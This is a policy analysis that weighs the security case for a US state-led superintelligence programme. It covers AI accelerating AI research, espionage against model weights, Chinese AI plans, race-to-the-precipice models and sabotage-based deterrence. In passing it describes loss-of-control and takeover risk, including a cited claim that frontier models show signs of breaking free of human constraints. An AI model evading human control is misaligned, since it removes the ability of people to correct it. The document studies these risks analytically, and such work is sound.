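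A secret programme is harder to rule out. Congress funds some military and intelligence work through classified parts of the budget, and only a few of its members know the details. Parts of Total Information Awareness, for instance, continued in secret for more than two years.

Some details of the public programmes are also unknown or unconfirmed. Outsiders cannot see the NSA's test or its threshold, so they can't judge whether the agency's director has set the threshold sensibly. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven director appointed in August had already left and that several other senior posts were empty, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this. When the Wilson Center reviewed the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations in August 2026, it could not verify any progress on 33 of them from public evidence. Work on some of these may be secret or may not have started.

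Still, a separate government effort at the frontier would be difficult to hide. It would need a very large data centre with its own power supply, and hundreds of specialists from a field where people notice when well-known colleagues disappear. The Manhattan Project stayed secret while employing more than 100,000 people, but the press was under wartime censorship and there were no commercial satellites to photograph the factories.

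It would be easier to hide a programme inside a frontier company. A defence agency could pay for a special version of a model the company was already training, built in its own data centre by a small group of staff with security clearances. From outside, this would look like ordinary commercial work. The lack of public evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that the Pentagon has its own secret frontier laboratory, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has a secret contract with a frontier company.

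## What is the security case for a state-led programme?

Advocates of a state-led programme argue that superintelligence may arrive soon, that the first country to have it could overpower all the others, and that a rival will build it if the United States doesn't. They also argue that private companies can't protect such a system from foreign spies and spend too little on learning to control it. A defence ministry could accept some of these premises and still reject a national project.

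### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him a few months earlier, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He tracked AI progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from more efficient algorithms. He thought that if the trend continued, AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and millions of copies working together could produce superintelligence before 2030.

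Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of superintelligence development by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration or an accident had alerted the security agencies. He thought a start-up could not be trusted with superintelligence any more than with nuclear weapons. He also started an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if others came to share his forecast.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Its definition of AGI included systems that surpass the best human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The practical details were mostly about procurement. Congress would let the government sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest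 priority rating. A transformer manufacturer, for example, would have to fill the AI project's orders before those of ordinary customers.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went further towards military leadership. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposed several parallel Manhattan-style programmes. One would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command, because the armed forces could grant permits and build quickly. SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned against the United States. It left open whether the government should nationalise the companies.

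SCSP argued in its memo that the country could afford several such programmes because AGI was "not a pure hardware game". That argument is much weaker now that frontier companies spend enormous sums on data centres. SCSP also called DARPA's AI Next campaign perhaps the high point of American ambition so far, although AI Next had largely missed large language models.

The most detailed version of the security case is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent 12 months on it. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers at frontier companies, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers, and toured a working AI data centre with some of the soldiers. They blacked out many passages to keep attack methods secret. They focused on what would make a national project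 fail, and mostly set aside how to organise one.

### How soon could superintelligence arrive?

In 2024 the forecast that superintelligence would arrive early depended mainly on extending trend lines. There is now more direct evidence, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure the effect. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

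Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's contribution accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

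Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are treated, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. A model may get better at fixing a program that fails its tests without getting better at deciding which research project is worth a year's work.

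METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check that evidence and have to trust METR's judgement in attributing the speed-up to AI.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before for Anthropic's total progress to double. This assumes that more training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of that progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the hidden evidence.

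Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Without extra computing power, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast. She puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

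The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only a little over three. Self-reports are also weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

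Google DeepMind's statements seem to conflict. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. In an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers the interview and cites figures from the October report, which found that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

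Both statements could be true. AI can do much of the work on a new model without making models improve faster overall, for instance if researchers still spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and more launches do not necessarily mean faster progress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, which would help in any case. The October finding is the better evidence because it came from a formal assessment.

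Forecasters have still moved their dates earlier. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He sees a real possibility of superintelligence that year but thinks some people now wrongly treat it as the expected outcome. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) brought the same debate to readers of the military news site Defense One.

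The first premise is therefore well supported if it means that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but arrival in 2027 is much less certain. Such an early date would also weaken the case for a new state programme. Harris and Harris expect some of the necessary security measures to take years, and a defence agency that started building a data centre today would probably finish it too late. In that case, the government could act in time only by working through companies that already have the computers and staff.

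### Would the first country gain a decisive strategic advantage?

Advocates usually propose three ways the first superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. It could break into rivals' computers, design better weapons, or speed up research until no rival could ever catch up.

Cyberattack is probably the fastest route, because software doesn't need a factory. A system that found unknown flaws in thousands of programs could attack power grids, military communications and a rival's AI data centres within days. Harris and Harris want a national project to pursue AI-powered ways to deny rivals certain capabilities, but they redacted the description of these methods, so readers can't judge whether they would work.

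Defenders can limit the damage from a cyberattack by disconnecting important systems, repairing flaws and restoring machines from backups. A country that lost most of its networks could also still have nuclear missiles on submarines at sea. To overcome such a country, the attacker would have to be confident of stopping almost every missile, and it could not safely test this beforehand. A superintelligence might find a way that nobody has thought of, which is a reason for caution but weak support for the claim that the advantage would be decisive.

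New weapons would take longer. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warned in a speech about AI that could design new biological weapons in minutes, and about overnight attacks on government leaders by thousands of armed drones. The drone attacks would require little new science. The attacker would mostly need better software and a way to get the drones near their targets.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that most major weapons depend much more on physical work. A new weapon usually starts with an observation from the battlefield. Scientists then establish the underlying principles, engineers design and test a prototype, and factories mass-produce it. AGI could greatly shorten the design stage, but people would still have to melt the new alloy, test the aircraft in a wind tunnel and retool the factory.

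If a missile takes ten years to develop and three of those are spent thinking and designing, an AI that does that work instantly cuts development to seven years. This would be a big gain, but the rival would still have seven years to notice and respond. Lavelle adds that designs also need fresh information from the field. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that performed poorly at high altitude until engineers acted on pilots' reports and gave it a different engine.

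Lavelle was writing about AGI, which he pictured as a large number of geniuses with laptops. A superintelligence might get round some of these limits by running better simulations, directing robots or designing weapons that existing factories could make. But early versions of these would probably fail in ways that only testing could reveal.

Aschenbrenner's argument relies mostly on AI speeding up research. He compared the outcome to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won with very few losses. If AI made all research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

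Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, but that the company's models improve only about twice as fast, because experiments need computers as well as ideas. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth about a year of progress without AI's help. Weapons research would probably gain less, because wind tunnels are harder to add than rented computers. The lead could become much larger if the acceleration compounds and AI also learns to build its own laboratories and factories, but nobody has shown this happening outside software.

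A large military advantage is likely, especially in cyber operations, while a decisive one is speculative. The difference would not matter for many defence purposes, because the Pentagon already pays a lot for an edge in a single field. But it matters for a national project, because supporters base their case on the idea that coming second would be a permanent defeat.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

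The third premise is that holding back would only hand the technology to China. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese AI investment plan of about $275 billion at Chinese prices, and SCSP points to two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI. Whether China's leaders want superintelligence is a separate question, because a government can spend heavily on AI for its factories and armed forces without trying to build superintelligence.

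Even if Chinese leaders do want superintelligence, the argument works only if they would build it whatever the United States did. If they were racing mainly because they feared an American lead, a publicly announced American project would help create the danger it was meant to guard against. An advocate can reply that no president could know whether China would build it regardless, and that it would be reckless to risk coming second because of a guess about another government's motives. That is a reasonable argument for staying capable of building the system, but a less convincing one for going as fast as possible.

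In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) argues that there are two races. The first is a competition with China for economic and military power, which he wants the United States to win through chip export controls, faster military adoption of AI and sales to allies. The second is a race towards superintelligence, which he describes as "humanity against time". He thinks nobody yet knows how to build advanced systems that people can reliably steer, so the first country to build superintelligence might simply be the first to lose control of it. He says this race "cannot be won with China—only survived", and proposes a treaty.

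This distinction shows that the second and third premises assume a superintelligence would do what its government wants. If it doesn't, an American superintelligence could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and building one before China would give the United States no advantage. Harris and Harris accept in a footnote that superintelligence may be impossible to control and that this should weigh heavily in national strategy. But they still want the United States to move fast because they consider China a serious competitor.

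Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment and spend several months on safety without falling behind, whereas a country level with its rival could not. This makes sense, but it requires leaders who would use the time that way and a lead that spies could not erase by copying a few files.

Beall lists nationalisation among the "extraordinary measures" the government should prepare for, including a Manhattan-scale project with allies. He would consider it mainly if AGI threatened the constitutional order or gave someone enough power to escape normal checks and balances. These are domestic threats, which a government could face even if China had no AI programme.

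### Can companies protect model weights from state spies?

The Harrises' most serious claim is that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company. If a spy copied the weights of a superintelligence, China would have the same system without paying for the training. In one scenario they describe, China waits until an American company is close to success, steals what it needs, sabotages the company's remaining work and gives the stolen technology to Chinese firms to finish. They therefore argue that the United States has no lead to protect until it secures its laboratories.

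Much of their evidence comes from unnamed sources. During an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives had shut down calls for better security. One researcher described a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former official of the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology said legislators would want to move the most sensitive AI research out of such companies if they knew how compromised one company might be.

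These witnesses had good reason to stay anonymous, since they could lose their jobs and some were criticising their own employers. But readers can't tell how many had seen evidence of a theft and how many were repeating what colleagues believed. A joke is evidence that staff suspected spying, but it doesn't establish that spying happened. "Penetrated" could also mean anything from one employee passing on gossip to China having a full copy of the newest model.

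The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are easier to check. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. Another group of hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. These cases show that Chinese spies are interested in these companies and sometimes succeed in stealing from them, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

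The visit to the data centre in November 2024 produced more specific evidence, though on sabotage. A former special forces soldier said he could destroy a key component of the $2 billion (approximate value) facility for less than $20,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. His estimate carries some weight because it was embarrassing to his employer. But the method is redacted, so independent engineers cannot check the $20,000 figure, and the authors add that cheap changes would block the simplest versions of the attack.

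Harris and Harris found a less visible weakness in the small chips that monitor the temperature and power supply of AI servers. These chips keep running when the server is off and have privileged access to its hardware. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them. Harris and Harris say we should expect China to be targeting the company. That is a sensible inference, but they do not report that China has done so. A Pentagon data centre would face the same risk if it bought the same servers.

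Current security almost certainly falls short of what superintelligence would need. A 2024 study by the think tank RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights, the highest meant to withstand the best-resourced state hackers. At that level, a company would store the weights on a completely isolated network, inspect its devices constantly and disable most communication in the hardware itself. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that this would be "really hard".

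The premise that companies can't secure their models is open to doubt, because they may be choosing not to. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises he guessed that the company's leaders knew about the danger and had accepted it, because tighter security would slow them down and make them lose the race. If he is right, the government could require all frontier companies to meet the same standard, so that none lost ground to the others. It could also vet staff, share intelligence on Chinese methods and test the companies' defences. It could do all of this without deciding what the next model should be.

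State ownership would not guarantee secrecy either. The Manhattan Project was a military programme under wartime security, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the bomb. Cost is a better argument for state ownership. The strictest security measures would slow research and might take years to build, and a company's investors may refuse to pay for them if the benefit goes to the whole country. The government may have to pay instead, but it can do this by contract without taking ownership.

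### Do markets underfund security and control?

A company has less reason than society to prevent a catastrophic AI accident, because the company would lose its business while the public could lose far more. It also can't charge for all the benefits of research that its competitors can read and use. Economists give the same two reasons for public spending on flood defences and basic science.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentives to manage national security risks, and expect voluntary information-sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. The government starts from a weak position because, by their figures, private owners hold almost 94% of the AI compute in the United States,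 which has about 74% of the world's total.

Frontier companies already study control, partly because customers want it and partly because a company whose model broke into somebody else's systems would face lawsuits. Some of this work also makes models more useful, so companies would do it anyway. They are less likely to pay for research on rare disasters, or for safeguards that only matter once a system is far more capable than anything on sale. They also have little reason to work on problems specific to the armed forces, as DARPA argued when it launched AI Forge.

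Beall wants alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to receive as much money as the Manhattan Project. That project cost more than $30 billion at today's prices, several times DARPA's annual budget. The first round of AI Forge limited each project to $1.5 million. It's doubtful that researchers could spend $30 billion well at short notice, since the field has a limited number of experienced people, but funding could rise far above AI Forge's level without reaching that sum.

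Egan and colleagues want the government to be able to test models, receive warnings from whistleblowers, change policy quickly and respond to accidents, but they do not propose a state programme to build AI. They would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, more money and make it the lead agency on AI risk. As their proposal illustrates, a market failure may justify public money or rules without justifying defence leadership.

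### What the premises justify

The case for defence funding of research depends only on the fifth premise and a modest version of the first. Even if superintelligence were 20 years away and gave nobody a decisive advantage, the Pentagon would still want to know why an AI agent had sent fuel to the wrong base, and how to stop an enemy from tampering with the agent's training data. Such research would also keep most of its value if China had no interest in superintelligence.

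The evidence on espionage supports spending on security rather than on a state-led programme. Today's models would be worth protecting from theft even if they never became superintelligent, because they are expensive and already useful for hacking. The government could pay for secure data centres, or make protection a condition of its contracts.

Supporters of a national project to build superintelligence have to show that the system could come soon, that coming second would be disastrous, that a rival would build it regardless and that companies could not protect it even with government help. They also have to show that people could control the system and that officials would run the project better than the companies. If these six claims were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 12%.

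That is only an illustration, because the claims are connected. Evidence that China was close to superintelligence, for example, would also make an early arrival more likely. An advocate could argue that a 12% chance of permanent defeat would justify expensive insurance. That would be a good argument if the project cost only money, but it could also bring an uncontrollable system closer or frighten a rival into speeding up, so small probabilities have to be weighed on both sides.

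Time pressure makes the choice harder, because slow research is least useful if superintelligence comes soon. If an AI takes over AI research in 2027, some AI Forge teams will finish their year of work on control after the system it was needed for has been built.

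## How would rival states respond?

A rival could respond to an American superintelligence programme by starting its own, stealing the results, sabotaging the work or negotiating. China matters most because it is the only rival with companies close to the frontier. Russia has no such companies, but it could still attack a data centre.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI widely. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. Neither plan gives a date for AGI or superintelligence. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, links this approach to a long Chinese tradition of treating science as an engine of development and state-building.

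Chinese state spending on AI is large but spread across the industry. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in loans, investment and other finance over five years. Alphabet plans to spend more than that on infrastructure this year. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies and local governments also spend heavily. Still, no published budget looks like a concentrated effort to build superintelligence.

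The Chinese armed forces want AI for much the same purposes as the Pentagon. In 2024, for example, researchers linked to the army's Academy of Military Science adapted one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing intelligence. ChatBIT is closer to the Pentagon's Project Maven than to a superintelligence programme.

Some Chinese companies have more ambitious plans than the government does. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same post gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly don't think about superintelligence. One exception is Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in a speech in September 2025.

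On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning about losing control of AI. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

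Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so the passage is unlikely to be only a message to foreigners. But it may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not call for slowing down. Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls for destroying trust between the great powers, and suggests that the powers begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and leave control of military AI until later.

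Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

Public evidence shows that the Chinese state is trying to spread AI through the economy and the armed forces, and that some Chinese companies want to go much further, but it does not show the state racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A secret programme is possible, and a Chinese company could build superintelligence without any decision by the state. China's plans could also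 change quickly if the United States announced a crash programme under military command.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are probably three to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Most estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. This roughly compares the two countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

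*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and by this measure the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January at four months on its own index.

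The gap in cyber ability is larger, which matters because cyberattack is the fastest of the proposed routes to a decisive strategic advantage. In October, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cyber work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, using earlier Chinese models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

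All these figures leave out unreleased models. American companies have stronger systems they have not released, and Chinese companies may too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

China is much further behind in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect the Chinese centre to remain far behind until at least 2028.

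Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far less hardware. This suggests that good methods spread quickly, whether through publication, imitation or theft. The American lead may therefore be hard to keep if it depends on ideas, but easier if the next advances depend on very large data centres.

### How rivalry can make both sides less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

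The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States has a capability lead of 0.3 over China, both sides know this, and enmity is 0.5, meaning that China values a successful American win half as much as its own. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.8, China can win the race by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. China would then succeed almost half the time, which is worth nearly 0.5 to it. Letting the United States win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so China cuts its safety.

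The United States can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.6. China would then have to lower its safety below 0.3 to win, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to China. Letting the United States win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to China, so it no longer gains by lowering its safety enough to win. The United States therefore wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

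If enmity rises to 1, then by the same reasoning American safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. In general, when both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at cases in which teams know less. For two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

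| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. This is awkward for governments, which spy to learn what the other side can do and rely on that knowledge for deterrence and arms agreements.

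The number of teams also matters. If nobody knows anyone's capability, five companies with an enmity of 0.3 face a 33% chance of disaster. Merging them into two teams would reduce that chance to zero if enmity stayed the same. But if the two teams were national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance would be 50%. A national project could therefore make a race safer by reducing the number of competitors, or more dangerous by replacing commercial rivalry with more hostile military rivalry.

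Nobody knows how to measure states' enmity or capability on the model's scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out much of what states would do. Capability is fixed, so a team cannot buy more chips, steal a rival's weights or sabotage its data centre. Teams know exactly how risky their choices are, and none can stop racing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the model's simplifications, including the assumption that every team has the same enmity towards every other.

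Some of the omissions make the model's estimate of the risk too high. Safety work slows a system's builders down, but it can also make the system more useful, for example by making it follow instructions reliably. Two other omissions make the estimate too low: a team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the model predicts, and theft would shrink the lead that allows the front-runner to be careful.

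### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might be able to dominate them if it kept control of the system, and they could all die if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

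Rival states would also have the means to sabotage a superintelligence programme. A frontier training run needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity, constant cooling and hundreds of skilled people, and an attacker could interfere with any of these. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance has less reason to make one. This form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because they expect to be destroyed in return. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would have to happen while the rival was still building its system.

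Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of escalating responses. A rival state would first spy on the project to find out how close it was to success. It could then sabotage the work secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

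This is an argument against the kind of Manhattan-style programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. China could see a giant data centre in the desert by satellite, and would know its purpose if the US government had announced that it was for winning a race to superintelligence. Schmidt helped make this argument, although his own think tank, SCSP, proposed such a cluster.

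The lower steps of the escalation ladder are believable, since a special forces source cited by Harris and Harris thought he could cripple a data centre cheaply. But deterrence also requires states to recognise a dangerous project, agree on what would justify an attack and keep any conflict limited, and all three are doubtful.

Buildings are the easiest part of a programme to detect. Cottier and Bye could estimate the computing power of Huawei's data centre from satellite images, but such images don't show whether the machines inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current measures of its ability are imprecise. A state could also run its project inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and it could hide an important new algorithm far more easily than a power station.

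Red lines are just as difficult to set. The obvious candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research, because Hendrycks and his co-authors think progress could then become too fast for rivals to respond. But there may be no clear moment when this happens. AI already does part of the research at several American companies, and the Chinese company Zhipu has said it wants a model that trains itself. Under a strict red line, the United States and China might both already have grounds to attack, while a loose one could let a state finish building superintelligence before anyone reacted.

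The greatest danger is escalation. Bombing an American data centre would be an attack on American soil, and Washington might retaliate against much more than Chinese computers. A cyberattack on the power supply could also cut power to hospitals. The attacker might gain little, since the target could restore its model from a backup and continue elsewhere. The United States has more computing power to fall back on than China, so China might need to attack earlier or more widely to cause the same delay.

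Supporters of the strategy can reply that deterrence doesn't have to be certain to work. Nuclear deterrence has also involved vague red lines and poor information, and even a moderate chance of sabotage might persuade a government not to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in one conspicuous project. But nuclear deterrence came close to failing more than once, so its record is a poor reason for confidence. The strategy is more convincing as a warning about how China might respond than as a plan for keeping the peace.

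### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a nuclear-armed state, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three circumstances. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have much less reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be difficult on this scale. Or China might expect to win,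 but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

If China can steal the programme's results, the United States pays for a system that both countries get, but security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work at a few sites, which would make a single attack more effective.

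Katzke and Futerman's second argument is that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. They add that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, because a slower rise would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump would also leave researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked. Their third argument is that whoever controlled such a system could escape democratic checks at home.

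They conclude that the superpowers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their text requires the reverse.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11%.

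The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival won't race before it is better off holding back. If it is above 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and use it to end all military threats might well set the value that high. Katzke and Futerman would reply that it had ignored the chance of war and disaster along the way.

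Racing can be rational for a single state. In one hypothetical case, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control, a government concerned only with its own survival would build it. Verified limits that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

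Katzke and Futerman are most persuasive against people who think both that superintelligence would be decisive and that a race for it would be peaceful. They are less persuasive about how China would behave, because they assume governments are better informed and more consistent than real ones usually are. In a war game they cite as evidence, countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader, but the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

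### The case for a larger lead

Those who favour an American lead can dispute the claim that China would attack. Nuclear powers have let rivals acquire dangerous new weapons before. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with until October 1964. China would have more reason for caution today, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the comparison is imperfect, because a superintelligence that gave the United States a decisive advantage would, by definition, remove China's ability to retaliate, which China's bomb did not do to the United States.

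A more modest reply is that a lead can be worth having even if it is not decisive. Aiming only for such a lead would largely avoid the trap, and Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. But this more limited aim also removes the main reason for a crash programme.

The best argument for a larger lead is Aschenbrenner's claim that it gives the leader more time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this claim, since the leader's safety rises with its lead when both sides know the size of that lead. But the leader can become less safe if the way it extends its lead also raises enmity. If an American programme increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety in the model would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

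The current lead over China is short. Even seven months is less than the 12 months DARPA allows for a single AI Forge project.

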